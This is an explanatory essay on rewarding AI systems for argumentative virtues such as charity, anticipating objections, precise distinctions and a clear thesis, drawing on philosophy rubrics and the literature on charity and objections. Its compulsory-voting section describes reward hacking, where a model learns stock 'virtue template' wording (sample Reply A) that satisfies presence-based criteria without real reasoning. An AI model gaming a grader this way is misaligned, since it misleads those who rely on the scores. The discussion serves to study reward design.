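# Rewarding charity, anticipated objections, precise distinctions and clear theses in AI argument

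## What is being proposed, and why reward the manner of arguing?

One proposal for training AI systems to reason about philosophy is to reward them for how well they argue, whatever they conclude. A developer would list the marks of good philosophical argument, grade a system's answers against the list, and train the system to score higher. The list would include four virtues that philosophy teachers already ask of their students. Charity means interpreting an argument in the most reasonable form that is still faithful to its author. Anticipating objections means raising and answering the objections a good critic would make. A precise distinction separates two things that a discussion has treated as one, and a clear thesis leaves no doubt about which claim the text defends.

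Language models are programs that first learn to write by predicting text. Developers then commonly train them further by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure changes the model so that answers like the well-rewarded ones become more likely. An outcome reward depends on whether the final answer is right. In mathematics it can come from comparing the model's answer with a known one, and in programming from running the model's code against tests. A process reward depends on how the model reaches an answer or argues for it, whatever the conclusion. Outcome rewards are common, but, as *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) notes, they need either a large set of questions with known answers or a costly system for verifying new answers. Nobody has a large set of philosophical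 questions with known answers.

### The missing answer key

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question "conceptual" if people have no accessible true answer to check against and no widely accepted way to settle it, but can still make progress by debating arguments. Examples are whether human beings have free will and whether utilitarianism (roughly, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most overall well-being) is the correct moral theory. A subject can contain both conceptual questions and questions of other kinds. In voting theory, for example, whether a given set of axioms contradicts itself is a mathematical question, while which properties a voting rule ought to have is a conceptual one.

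Other fields lack quick answers too, but they have ways around the problem. Nobody can check a twenty-year forecast today, but a developer can grade a model on shorter forecasts, or on old ones whose results are known. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, points out that philosophy, and ethics especially, never gets this sort of empirical feedback. Philosophers do agree on some points. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, suggests that they now plausibly know that logical positivism is false, though serious philosophers once believed it. But as Carlsmith says, agreement doesn't settle whether a view is right, and a model rewarded for matching the consensus would also learn its errors.

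The gap matters to people who want AI help with these questions. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) are concerned with problems such as how to govern AI and how to avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation, where evidence is thin and people have to rely heavily on argument. They think it matters a good deal whether AI becomes useful for this work before it acquires dangerous abilities. They also say that models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify by experiment or proof, because current training depends on reliable feedback.

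Their results from August 2026 loosely fit that picture. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 98% of multiple-choice questions in decision theory, the study of rational choice. On a test that asks models to rate arguments as human experts rate them, the best models were still well below the researchers' estimate of the highest achievable score. The two tests may simply differ in difficulty, so the comparison is weak evidence about the cause of the gap. A 2025 study by Cooper and colleagues is more suggestive. It compared models that reasoned at length before answering with the same or similar models that did not, and found little difference in how well they judged philosophical critiques. The study's best guess was that models learn lengthy reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that the skill does not carry over. Scores on the 2026 tests had been rising steadily, however,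 and the 2026 researchers guessed that the argument-rating test would begin to saturate in about a year, so general progress may narrow the gap somewhat even without a special reward.

### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

If the conclusion can't be checked, the reward has to depend on something else, and the obvious candidate is the argument. The case for this rests on the claim that people can often tell how good an argument is without knowing whether its conclusion is true.

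One can say a fair amount about an objection while remaining undecided about the theory it targets. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary speakers, Alice and Bob. Alice proposes utilitarianism. Bob might reply with the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments in which our moral reactions to an action seem to depend on more than its consequences, or he might object that utilitarianism has problems when the amounts of well-being are infinite. The trolley objection has more centrality, meaning that the theory depends more on the claim it attacks. The objection from infinity is easier to make strong, where strength means how far an objection refutes the claim it attacks, because a careful version is hard to dispute, while the trolley objection always appeals to intuition. Both assessments depend on context. If Alice said at the outset that the theory covers only finite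 cases, the objection from infinity becomes almost irrelevant. If she has already dealt with the theory's counterintuitive results, merely mentioning the trolley problem is a weak objection.

Cooper and colleagues admit that they find the claim hard to justify theoretically, and they appeal to experience instead. Philosophers have settled few of their large debates, yet both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. The researchers give a small example from their own dataset of expert-rated arguments, in which raters with opposite views on whether an objection's conclusion was correct agreed closely, after discussion, on how strong the objection was. They conclude that rating arguments substantially reduces subjectivity but cannot remove it.

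Some arguments are hard to score with a reward that is supposed to ignore conclusions. Suppose an argument hinges on the existence of God and a critic simply denies it. The rater cannot score the denial without taking a side. Intuition pumps, which are invented cases that work by drawing a reaction from the reader, raise a similar problem. The raters found that their own intuitions affected their scores, and people's intuitions tend to match the conclusions they accept. A preference for certain conclusions can therefore enter the reward through judgments about argument. Cooper and colleagues found that this caused much less disagreement than differences over what a text meant, though they allow that other raters might have produced a different result.

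A second reason for optimism is that good philosophy is easier to recognise than to write. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of Derek Parfit, the British moral philosopher, whose quality is plain to many readers who could not work at that level. The post proposes that human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether they agree with the graders. Developers would use the grades to produce better systems, which would then grade the next generation, and so on. Graders could still treat a wild conclusion, such as that the Earth is flat, as evidence of bad reasoning.

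The same post raises the most serious doubt about the plan. Perhaps the ideal Kantian, who holds that some duties bind us whatever the consequences, argues neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian. Rewarding skill in argument would then produce excellent advocates of incompatible views, and the process might never converge on the truth. Cooper and colleagues do hold that evaluating arguments helps people reach conclusions, but their support is that people typically reach conclusions this way, which doesn't show how often the conclusions are right. This doesn't matter to someone who wants the AI to give the best case on each side of a question, but it might matter a lot to someone who wants the answer.

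### A rubric from a philosophy department

A teacher who marks philosophy essays has the same problem on a smaller scale, since the teacher has to grade students who may defend conclusions the teacher rejects. Many teachers use a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often weighted. A grader, either a person or a language model, scores a text by deciding whether it meets each criterion. Developers already use rubrics in AI training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a method in which checklist-style rubrics supply the reward.

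In *Grading According to a Rubric*, Mara Harrell (2005) describes how one such list came about at Carnegie Mellon University. Harrell had been marking with a simple grid of categories and points, and students asked what phrases like "well-developed argument" meant. While trying to answer, Harrell began to wonder whether the person who had written the phrases knew either. Harrell then wrote a much longer document that describes four levels of performance, from excellent to unacceptable, for each part of a paper. Harrell assigns points to suit the assignment. In one example, worth 100 points in all, students argue whether Neo, the hero of the film *The Matrix*, knows anything.

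The rubric includes something close to each of the four virtues, though the words "charity" and "distinction" don't appear in it. The quotations below come from the top level of each row in Harrell's *Paper Grading Rubric*, and the points come from the *Matrix* assignment.

| Virtue | Nearest row | What an excellent paper has | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear thesis | Thesis | "A clear statement of the main conclusion of the paper" | 5 |
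| Anticipating objections | Counter-Arguments | Objections "both obvious and unobvious", with "original and/or thoughtful responses" | 10 |
| Charity | Text | "highly accurate and precise summarization, description and/or paraphrasing of text" | 5 |
| Precise distinctions | Analysis | A breakdown of the argument or problem "into relevant parts" | 10 |
| Precise distinctions | Clarity | "All words are chosen for their precise meanings" | 6 |

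Charity is the loosest match, since a writer can accurately paraphrase an opponent's weakest passage. These five rows account for 36 of the 100 points, and another 30 go to the premises and whether they support the thesis. A reward built on the four virtues alone would leave out the part of the rubric that covers whether the argument works. Harrell also does not want every virtue in every paper, and tells students writing short papers to concentrate on their own positive case and leave counter-arguments aside.

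Other departments ask for similar things. The University at Buffalo's *Undergraduate Grading Rubrics* reserve the top mark for papers whose counterarguments are "anticipated and addressed effectively", and place papers two levels lower if they mention counterarguments without rebutting them.

When Harrell showed the rubric to the department's teaching assistants, many feared that it would make writing too mechanical. Harrell answered that for many students philosophical writing may need to be mechanical at first, because people have to master the basics before they can be creative. That answer is sensible for students, who go on to other courses and readers, but less reassuring for a model, because training, for as long as it lasts, will keep pushing the model toward whatever earns the score.

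### Two replies about compulsory voting

A small example shows what is at stake. Take this argument:

> Voting should be compulsory, because governments neglect the poor where the poor do not vote.

It is a compressed form of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* (2016) calls the Demographic Argument. Where voting is voluntary, the rich turn out more than the poor. Politicians tend to give voters what they want, so they favour the people who turn out. Compulsion would bring the poor to the polls, and politicians would then have to attend to them. Now suppose a model in training produces two replies. Reply A reads:

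> I will argue that voting should be compulsory. Those who disagree raise thoughtful and important concerns, and their view deserves respect. Some may object that compulsion violates citizens' freedom to stay at home. However, freedom is not absolute, and a healthy democracy needs everyone to take part. It is also important to distinguish between rights and duties: a right is something we may do, while a duty is something we must do. For these reasons, voting should be compulsory.

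Reply B reads:

> The argument assumes that poor people who are made to vote would vote in their own interest, because otherwise a government that neglected them would not lose votes for it. But some people who did not want to vote may tick a box at random, and random ballots give no party a reason to court the poor. So the argument justifies compulsory voting only where most of the people it brings to the polls would vote in their own interest.

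The replies are about the same length and both favour compulsory voting, though B favours a narrower form of it. An outcome reward could hardly separate them even if someone knew the right answer.

Reply A has a thesis, a courtesy to opponents, an objection with an answer, and a distinction. But it never mentions the poor, who were the whole reason given for compulsion. It is courteous to opponents without describing what any of them think, and its argument never uses the distinction between rights and duties. With a few nouns changed, the text would work equally well for compulsory vaccination. A virtue template is stock wording of this kind, which looks like an argumentative virtue but which a writer can produce without exercising that virtue.

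Reply B targets a premise that the argument needs but does not state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the same assumption among those on which the Demographic Argument depends. The political philosopher Chiara Destri defends the worry about random ballots in the Blog of the APA's *Is Compulsory Voting More Democratic?* (2025), which treats votes cast without reasons as a deeper problem than lost freedom, the critics' usual complaint. Supporters of compulsion can answer that it still raises the total number of considered votes, though Destri replies that the meaningless ballots may come mostly from people with less money and education, leaving the informed with even more influence. B also misses what may be the better objection to the unstated premise, which is that political scientists overwhelmingly find that people vote for what they take to be the national interest rather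 than their own. Still, a defender of compulsory voting would learn something from B, and it is hard to see what they would learn from A.

A careful grader using Harrell's descriptors would probably score B higher than A. A's answer to the objection about freedom is close to what Harrell calls "mere claims of refutation", worth 6 points out of 10 in the *Matrix* assignment, and its distinction does not pick out a relevant part of the problem, which could lose A all 10 points for analysis. B might lose a point or two for not stating its thesis until the last line. But these scores depend on a grader who can tell a relevant distinction from an irrelevant one. Many rubrics also contain presence-based criteria, which a text meets just by containing something, such as a counterargument. If a rubric asks only whether the reply states a thesis at the start, acknowledges the other side, answers an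 objection and draws a distinction, A gets full marks and B does not, and a model trained on those marks will learn to write like A. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward without achieving what the reward was supposed to measure.

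## What makes a reconstruction charitable, and how could that be checked?

Charity requires more than accurate paraphrase, which is the standard in Harrell's rubric, but philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about what else it requires. The question is hard partly because the "principle of charity" began as a rule for working out what a speaker's words mean, and the reasons for following it there don't fully apply to criticising an argument.

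### From translating strangers to criticising arguments

The philosopher Neil Wilson introduced the term "principle of charity" in 1959. He proposed that a translator deciding whom or what a speaker is referring to should pick whatever makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. W. V. O. Quine applied the idea to translating an entirely unfamiliar language. He thought that if a translation attributes an absurd belief to the speakers, the translator has probably made a mistake.

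Donald Davidson made the strongest claim, that charity isn't optional, because nobody could begin to understand a speaker without counting that speaker right about most things. *The Paradox of Charity* (Lewiński, 2012) retells one of his examples, in which an English speaker hears Kurt, a German, agree with the sentence "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby. The listener can infer that the words mean "It is raining", but only by assuming that Kurt is usually right about the weather.

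Someone criticising a newspaper column already knows the language. In *A New Approach to Charity*, Govier (1987) argues that this leaves the critic with much smaller problems, such as deciding whether a columnist who writes that nuclear weapons "will not disappear" means never or not for the next twenty years. Even an uncharitable critic will understand most of the column, so critics need a reason other than comprehension to be charitable. Michael Scriven, whose 1976 textbook *Reasoning* contains the classic account of charity toward arguments, gave two reasons. Charity is fair to the author, and it saves work because an author can easily reword a weakly stated argument to escape an objection. Jonathan Adler later added that the strongest version of an argument tests the reasoning most severely.

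Govier thinks that none of these reasons supports charity in every case. If a columnist with 100,000 readers writes something ambiguous about nuclear weapons, it may be more responsible to point out the ambiguity than to assume the better meaning. And a critic who improves the premises, as Adler's reason might encourage, is testing an argument the author did not give. Govier's own reason is that people who argue are normally trying to offer good reasons for things they believe, so critics should presume this until they have evidence against it. This presumption does not extend to a twenty-second television advertisement.

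### What a charitable critic does

*Charity Begins at Home* (Johnson, 1981) noted that textbook authors were using "charity" to name several different instructions. The least controversial is to be faithful to the text, which includes noticing jokes and qualifications. Johnson used to give students a *Windsor Star* editorial that opposed licences for cats and joked that "you can no more license cats than you can license the wind". Many students accused the editorialist of a faulty analogy, sometimes objecting that nobody can own the wind. Govier's reply to Johnson, *Uncharitable Thoughts About Charity*, accepts this kind of charity without reservation, since it amounts to reading carefully.

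Authors rarely state every premise, so a critic also has to supply the missing ones. Johnson's rule is to add the weakest premise that connects the stated reason to the conclusion, which commits the author to as little as possible. The rule can be hard to apply even to a one-line argument such as "She's a redhead, so she's probably quick tempered." Scriven supplied the premise that most redheaded women are quick tempered. Johnson suggested instead that most redheads are. Johnson's premise claims more, since it also covers men, but it is easier to defend because the author doesn't have to explain why hair colour affects only women's tempers.

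When the words and context support several readings equally well, Govier thinks the critic should choose the one that gives the most plausible argument. Govier calls this moderate charity. For example, the president of Atomic Energy of Canada once claimed that all the evidence showed reactor waste could be "safely disposed of" underground. "Safely" could mean with no risk at all or with a small, acceptable risk, and a charitable critic assumes the small risk. But choosing the reading of each sentence that is easiest to defend can weaken the whole argument. Lewiński considers the argument "Don't trust him, he's a liar." The premise is easy to defend if a liar is anyone who has ever lied, but then it gives almost no reason for distrust. Taking "liar" to mean someone who lies habitually makes the argument much better, though the premise then needs more evidence.

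The most contentious demand is to credit the author with good sense. Scriven wanted critics to interpret a passage as what a sensible person would probably have meant, but authors do not always argue sensibly. In 1981 William French Smith, the nominee for US Attorney General, had to justify belonging to clubs that discriminated against women and minorities, and compared this with membership of the Boy Scouts or the Davis Cup tennis team. Deleting the comparisons would make his reply more sensible, but it would leave hardly any argument and remove points that Smith himself made. Johnson accepted giving authors the benefit of the doubt but rejected whitewashing their arguments.

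Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett, whose work Govier draws on, make a similar point about Hegel, who wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. A translator who removed the contradiction to make Hegel sound reasonable would also remove his claim that motion is contradictory.

### Straw men and iron men

Most warnings about misrepresentation concern the straw man, a weakened or distorted version of a view that a critic attacks instead of the view itself. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (Aikin and Casey, 2014) gives an example in which one person reports that many philosophers want to amend their association's system of job interviews, and another replies that completely abandoning the system would be undesirable. Critics can also mislead without distorting anything, using what Aikin and Casey call a weak man. They accurately report an opponent's worst argument, refute it,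 and treat the whole position as refuted. For instance, a critic might dismiss the case for local food after showing only that it saves little fuel. In a hollow man, the critic invents a silly view and attributes it to unnamed people, often with the words "some say".

All of these moves have harmless uses. A teacher may rebut a popular bad argument before turning to better ones. Aikin and Casey hold that the moves become fallacies when a critic uses them to end a discussion too early and to make opponents look incompetent.

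A critic can also distort a view by improving it. A steelman is the strongest version of a view, which may go beyond what its holders said. Aikin and Casey call an argument that a critic has strengthened in this way an "iron man". Sometimes this helps. Suppose a student complains that nobody could choose principles of justice without knowing anything about themselves, as John Rawls's theory asks us to imagine. A teacher might restate this as the objection that our social relations make us who we are. The student probably didn't mean that, but learns how to make a better contribution.

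Their example of a harmful iron man begins with a 2012 interview in which the Republican politician Eric Cantor falsely denied that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger defended Cantor by arguing that taxes were lower overall after Reagan's presidency, and accused the interviewer of dishonesty. The claim about overall taxes was more defensible than Cantor's, and substituting it made the interviewer's correct objection look like a mistake.

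Lewiński describes a more general form of this problem, the paradox of charity. For example, a student tells a sceptical friend that the weekend "wasn't that bad" because "some of us managed to get a ticket" to a sold-out concert. In strict logic, "some" can mean one person, but in ordinary conversation it suggests at least three. If only one person got in, the student's argument survives on the logical reading, but the friend can refute it on the ordinary one. Someone analysing the exchange therefore cannot be fully charitable to both the student and the friend.

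Lewiński's solution is to require charity only of an outside analyst, and only when the text, the context and the arguers themselves leave the meaning unsettled. The analyst then favours the defender in constructive settings and the critic in critical ones. The arguers may choose the easiest objection, provided their reading is plausible, because a vigorous contest exposes bad arguments. If a model writes both the objection and the reply, a rubric containing only "be charitable" doesn't specify which side should get the benefit of the doubt.

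Steelmanning can also replace someone's argument with the critic's own. Govier warns, "With too much charity we will seek understanding of others to find only ourselves." Critics judge what is reasonable by their own standards, so the more they improve someone's argument, the more it will resemble what they already think.

Stevens (2021), in *Charity for Moral Reasons?*, calls this toxic charity and considers it at least as humiliating as not attempting charity. Yet Stevens defends a more demanding charity than Govier's. Stevens argues that when you argue with people, you invite them to treat you as someone who has reasons, and if you then make no effort to understand theirs, you are only pretending to return the respect. Failing to make that effort can also harm people, because a decision may ignore their interests, much as if they could raise a hand in a vote but nobody counted it. Stevens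 concludes that even sloppy arguments usually deserve some effort, since many people cannot state their reasons any better.

Stevens avoids the toxic version by asking the critic to try to find the reasons the other person is trying to give, as that person sees them, rather than reasons the critic would find convincing. Nobody can do this perfectly, so the critic should offer an interpretation and invite corrections. This seems to answer Govier's complaint as well as anything could, though it works only when the other person is available. It also answers only part of Lewiński's case. Stevens accepts that a contest needs less charity if both sides care more about truth than victory and are about equally skilled, but thinks many real arguments don't meet those conditions.

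### Asking the people who hold the view

A grader cannot detect a straw man from the critic's text alone. As Aikin and Casey (2017) point out in *Straw man*, a reader has to know what the view is to notice that it has been misrepresented. In two well-known tests, people who hold the view supply that knowledge.

In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends four rules for criticism, which he credits to the social psychologist and game theorist Anatol Rapoport. *Tools for Thinking* (2014) quotes them in full. The critic first restates the other person's position so clearly, vividly and fairly that the other person wishes they had put it that way. The critic then lists points of agreement, especially any that are not widely shared, and mentions anything learned from the other person. Only then may the critic object. In *Seven Tools for Thinking*,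 Dennett writes that critics need such rules because the thrill of the chase leads them to pick easy targets, which are usually irrelevant to the real issues.

Only the rule about restatement tests whether the critic has understood, since a critic can list agreements and lessons in stock phrases. The author's approval of a restatement is good evidence of understanding, but it does not prove that the restatement matches what the author originally meant. Lewiński imagines a vague arguer who hears someone else's improved version of the argument and says that this was the intended meaning all along. That may be true, or the arguer may have just acquired a better argument. Approval does at least show that the critic has not substituted a view the author would reject. It could in principle be used as a training reward, but only when the author is alive to give it.

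The other test is the ideological Turing test, named after the test in which a computer tries to pass for a human being. Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, proposed it in 2011 to check the economist Paul Krugman's claim that liberals could simulate conservatives' views but conservatives could not simulate liberals'. In the version that Noahpinion's *against ideological turing test* (2014) quotes, Caplan joins five liberal social scientists in a chat room, and liberal readers ask questions for an hour and vote on who is the impostor. Krugman then does the same among libertarians. Someone who passes is able to "state opposing views as clearly and persuasively as their proponents", as Caplan puts it in a passage quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Anthropic has since adopted the idea as a standard for its Claude models.

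An early attempt showed that the set-up can strongly affect the result. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), a libertarian who had tried to write liberal arguments reported that more readers thought the attempt failed than succeeded. But the readers knew the author's real views, which put them on guard. The author also blamed the lack of aggressive rhetoric. If that is right, the readers were judging tone as well as argument.

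This matters more for a language model than for Krugman or Caplan, because a model trained to predict text might pass the test by imitating the manner of typical believers, including their bad arguments. Caplan also conceded that the test works poorly for very idiosyncratic views, and many philosophical positions are idiosyncratic. The test would be better evidence of charity if the judges had to say whether they accept the reasons given, rather than whether the author sounded like one of them.

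### A test of reconstruction without a panel

Comparing a reconstruction with a reference answer takes less work. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) does this with three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, which base morality on outcomes, on duties and rights, and on character, respectively. A language model extracted arguments from the articles and rewrote them as explicit premises and a conclusion, and expert reviewers then removed about a third of them. The researchers gave twelve models a passage with either the premises or the conclusion and asked them to supply whichever was missing.

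A language-model grader decided which of a model's claims matched the reference. Precision is the share of the model's claims that match, and recall is the share of the reference claims that the model recovers. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference has one conclusion and a model lists four candidates, one of them correct, precision is 0.25 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.4. The twelve models averaged between 0.39 and 0.51. They scored about 0.08 higher on premises than on conclusions. The researchers' explanation is that a model can often find premises in the passage but has to combine several of them to reach a conclusion.

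Much of the shortfall in the scores came from the format. Kierans and colleagues read the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.5 and found that it was attempting the task rather than refusing to discuss theories it might reject. Models lost points by listing too many conclusions, stating them too generally, or splitting one claim into two. For example, one reference conclusion was that deception and promise-breaking are wrong even when they cause no pain. A model that stated this as two conclusions, one about deception and one about promise-breaking, could score zero. The researchers then changed the task for five models, most of them newer.

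| Change to the task | Effect on F1 |
|---|---|
| State how many premises to list | Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.510 to 0.662, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.488 to 0.665 |
| Ask for only the most likely conclusion | GPT-5.1 rose to 0.667, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 0.200 |
| Remove the passage when asking for conclusions | Little harm and often a gain, of 0.13 to 0.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Explain what counts as an argument | Gains of 0.07 to 0.11 for three models when the prompt also named the theory, none for Gemini 3.1 Pro |

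All five models scored between 0.65 and 0.68 when each used its best format. Those scores overstate the models' performance, because the researchers picked the formats after seeing the results. A single set of instructions for every model raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.58. Nobody knows how well a human expert would do, and the grader agreed only moderately with a human rater.

A critic who cannot say what reasons an author gave cannot choose the fairest reading of them, so charity requires recovering the premises first. The models could do much of this for well-known arguments, and their successors can probably do more. But they recovered conclusions about as well without the passage, which suggests that they had already learned the arguments. With a less orthodox author, a model that works this way may substitute the textbook argument for the author's, as Govier fears. The researchers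 did not remove the passage when asking for premises, so the experiment doesn't show how far premise recovery depends on reading it. The models also weren't trying to refute anyone, so the scores don't show whether they would weaken an argument in order to refute it.

The reference answers are not always charitable either. One encyclopedia passage suggests that a right against being used merely as a means explains why many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not kill one person for organs that could save five. Explaining this difference gives the right some support. The benchmark's version instead takes the right as a premise, adds that it forbids using people's bodies, labour or talents, and concludes that one must never use them in that way. This argument is nearly circular, and a model that recovered the better one might lose points.

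### Courtesy and charity in the two replies

Phrases such as "proponents rightly note" and "their view deserves respect" are virtue templates, or surface markers of charity. To check whether a reconstruction is actually charitable, a grader would need to see the original argument alongside the reply. The grader could then ask whether people who hold the view would accept the restatement, whether the argument needs every added premise, and whether the text allowed a better reading.

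Despite its compliments, Reply A attributes only one objection to the opponents of compulsory voting, that compulsion violates the freedom to stay at home, and gives no reason for it. Critics do make this objection, so Reply A isn't a hollow man, but no critic would wish they had put it that way. A reader also couldn't recover the original argument from Reply A, because it leaves out the poor.

Reply B contains no praise, but it largely reconstructs the argument by supplying a missing premise, that poor people would vote in their own interest. This premise is stronger than necessary. The argument needs only that governments would lose some of these new votes by neglecting the poor, and voters who care about the country as a whole might also vote against a government for that neglect. By Johnson's rule, B should have supplied this weaker premise. A defender of compulsory voting would be more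 likely to accept it, and the evidence about voting for the national interest would no longer count so clearly against the argument. B's objection about random ballots would still apply.

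## What does it take to anticipate an objection well?

A fair reconstruction of an argument shows where critics could attack it, and Ralph Johnson thinks arguers have a duty to deal with those attacks themselves. His *Manifest Rationality* (2000) divides an argument into an illative core (the premises and the conclusion they support) and a dialectical tier, in which the arguer answers standard objections and rival positions. Johnson calls these duties "dialectical obligations", and compares an argument that neglects them to a two-storey house without its second storey.

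Johnson's reason is that people argue to persuade others rationally, which would be unnecessary if nobody doubted the conclusion. Aikin (2018), in *Why the Dialectical Tier is an Epistemic Animal*, explains that Johnson also wants the rationality to be "manifest", meaning that the audience can see it for themselves. People whose objections have gone unanswered can't see it, however good the premises are.

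Govier's *Arguing Forever?* (1997) supports the basic idea and adds a logical reason for it. Premises can be reasonable to accept but false, and they can support a conclusion without guaranteeing it, so someone on the other side may also have a good argument. For example, a case against Canada selling a nuclear reactor to China needs both reasons for opposing the sale and replies to people who favour it.

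Many people find it hard to anticipate objections. Govier describes a study in which the psychologist Deanna Kuhn interviewed 160 people aged 14 to 70 about the causes of unemployment, failure at school and ex-prisoners' return to crime. Between 30 and 40 percent could not describe a view different from their own, and half could not state an objection to their own view. One said, "I don't know. I seem to have covered everything." Graduate students in philosophy did extremely well. Govier takes this as evidence that teaching helps, though people who argue well may also be more likely to study philosophy.

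A language model is unlikely to get stuck in this way. It can list many objections to almost anything, so it is more likely to have trouble choosing among them and answering them.

### Which objections, and how many?

No arguer can answer every objection. As Govier points out, someone could finish a complete case on 30 November 1997 and meet a new objection on 1 December. Govier therefore distinguishes an Exhaustive Case, which covers every objection and rival position that anyone has raised by a given time, from a Good Case, which covers only the significant ones. In both, the main argument must be sound, and the arguer must fairly state each objection they discuss and either rebut it with a good argument or amend the original position.

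An objection can be significant because it is logically serious, meaning that the position or the argument for it would fail if the objection were right. It can also be significant because the audience takes it seriously, even if the arguer finds it silly. Govier considered using logical seriousness alone, but worried that arguers would then judge for themselves which objections were serious and favour their own side. Govier doesn't claim to have solved the problem of how to select objections.

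Jonathan Adler thinks even this asks too much. On Aikin's account, Adler accepts that arguers have some duty to consider objections, but only a loose one, because time is limited and inquiry depends on a division of labour. Arguers may dismiss an objection without explaining why if they have good reason to think it fails. Amy Ohler adds that answering criticism you know to be misguided is in one sense irrational.

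Aikin replies with the case of an expert who has known about a listener's objection for years and has good reasons to ignore it. The expert's evidence supports the conclusion, so the argument succeeds in an absolute sense. But the listener doesn't know those reasons and sees only someone dogmatically ignoring a serious problem, so the argument fails in what Aikin calls the relational sense, which depends on the audience.

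The right standard depends on who is reading. A model can skip objections that specialists dismissed long ago when it writes for specialists, but often not when it writes for the public. During training, the audience is whoever grades the text. If the grader judges the text by whichever objections come to mind, the model will learn to answer those and won't be penalized for leaving out better ones.

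There is also the problem of when to stop. If every argument needs a dialectical tier, and the replies in that tier are themselves arguments, then every reply needs a tier of its own, and so on without end. Govier considers three ways of assessing the replies:

- The assessor can ignore their quality, but then an arguer could satisfy the duty by saying anything at all.
- The assessor can check only whether each reply's premises support its conclusion, but a reply that passes may still face strong objections.
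- The assessor can demand a full dialectical tier for each reply, which starts the regress.

Aikin compares this to an old problem about knowledge, in which every reason seems to need a further reason, and expects any solution to that problem to solve this one too. Govier is fairly relaxed about endless argument, since few questions worth arguing about are ever finally settled. Johnson later weakened the original definition, so that only a paradigm case of an argument must have a dialectical tier.

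The regress makes it very hard to say when an argument is complete. It matters less to a grader, who can check whether a text has dealt with the most important objections, given its length, and whether the replies have obvious faults. Harrell's advice that students leave counter-arguments out of short papers fits this approach, since a short paper may have no room to answer them properly.

### Three conditions, and the two replies

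These debates suggest three conditions for anticipating an objection well. The objection must challenge something the thesis needs. It must be one that a real critic could press, not one the writer invented because it was easy to answer. And the writer must either answer it adequately or change the thesis.

To decide whether an answer meets an objection, you need to know what kind of damage the objection does. Aikin borrows the idea of a defeater from the theory of knowledge. A defeater is, roughly, new information that leaves you no longer justified in believing your conclusion. An undercutting defeater removes your support without showing that the conclusion is false. If you believe something because a witness told you, learning that the witness had a motive to lie undercuts your belief. A rebutting defeater gives you reason to think the conclusion is false, as a reliable video contradicting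 the witness would.

Replies also come in two kinds. A restoring reply removes the objection so that the original evidence supports the conclusion again, for instance by showing that the witness had no such motive. A reestablishing reply supports the conclusion with new evidence, such as the testimony of a better witness. The difference matters when a grader is judging an argument and not just its conclusion, because a reestablishing reply can save the thesis without answering the objection to the original argument.

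Reply A's objection about the freedom to stay at home is a rebutting one, since it gives a reason against compulsion even if compulsion would help the poor. The objection is well chosen, because the thesis needs compulsion to be permissible and real critics raise it, but the answer is weak. "Freedom is not absolute" is true, but it gives no reason for restricting this particular freedom. A's other remark, that a healthy democracy needs everyone to take part, could begin a reestablishing reply. But A gives no evidence for it, and a critic could accept it and still deny that the state may force people to vote. A better answer might be that a voting law can allow blank ballots, so that people have to turn up but don't have to support anyone.

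Reply B's objection about random ballots is undercutting because it attacks the link between bringing poor people to the polls and giving politicians a reason to help them. The argument needs that link, and the earlier example of Destri shows that a real critic can raise this objection. Reply B therefore narrows the thesis to places where most of the new voters would vote in their own interest.

The objection doesn't require that much change. If 40 percent of the new voters cast considered votes and the other 60 percent voted at random, politicians would still have a reason to court the 40 percent, though a weaker one. B also omits freedom, which is probably the first objection many readers would raise. B's answer to its chosen objection is much better than A's, but B doesn't make a Good Case by Govier's standard either.

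### What happens when students are told to include objections?

Myside bias is the tendency to give reasons for one's own view and leave out the other side. Wolfe and Britt (2008), in *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation*, found it among students who thought of arguing mainly as presenting facts. If this view of argument causes the bias, some students leave out objections because they don't realise that objections belong in an argument, and a simple instruction might help.

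Nussbaum and Kardash (2005) instructed college students to rebut opposing reasons in their essays. In *Do Goals Affect the Structure of Students' Argumentative Writing Strategies?*, Ferretti and colleagues (2009) tried something similar with fourth and sixth graders. They gave some children only a general goal for their essays and others a more elaborate goal that prompted them to write rebuttals. The children with the elaborate goal wrote more persuasive essays that responded more to other standpoints.

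It is hard to tell from this result whether the children reasoned better. Measures of argumentative structure strongly predicted the essays' quality and accounted for the effect of the goal. Looking for objections may have improved the children's thinking, which the structure of their essays then reflected. Or the children may have added the parts they were asked for, and raters liked essays with those parts. Nearly all the children defended their view by arguing from consequences.

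Wolfe, Britt and Butler (2009) showed people short arguments that handled a counterargument in different ways, such as rebutting, dismissing or conceding it. Readers agreed more with the claim, rated the argument more highly and thought better of the author when the argument rebutted a counterargument than when it included none. But each reader saw several versions, so the one-sided arguments may have looked bad only by comparison.

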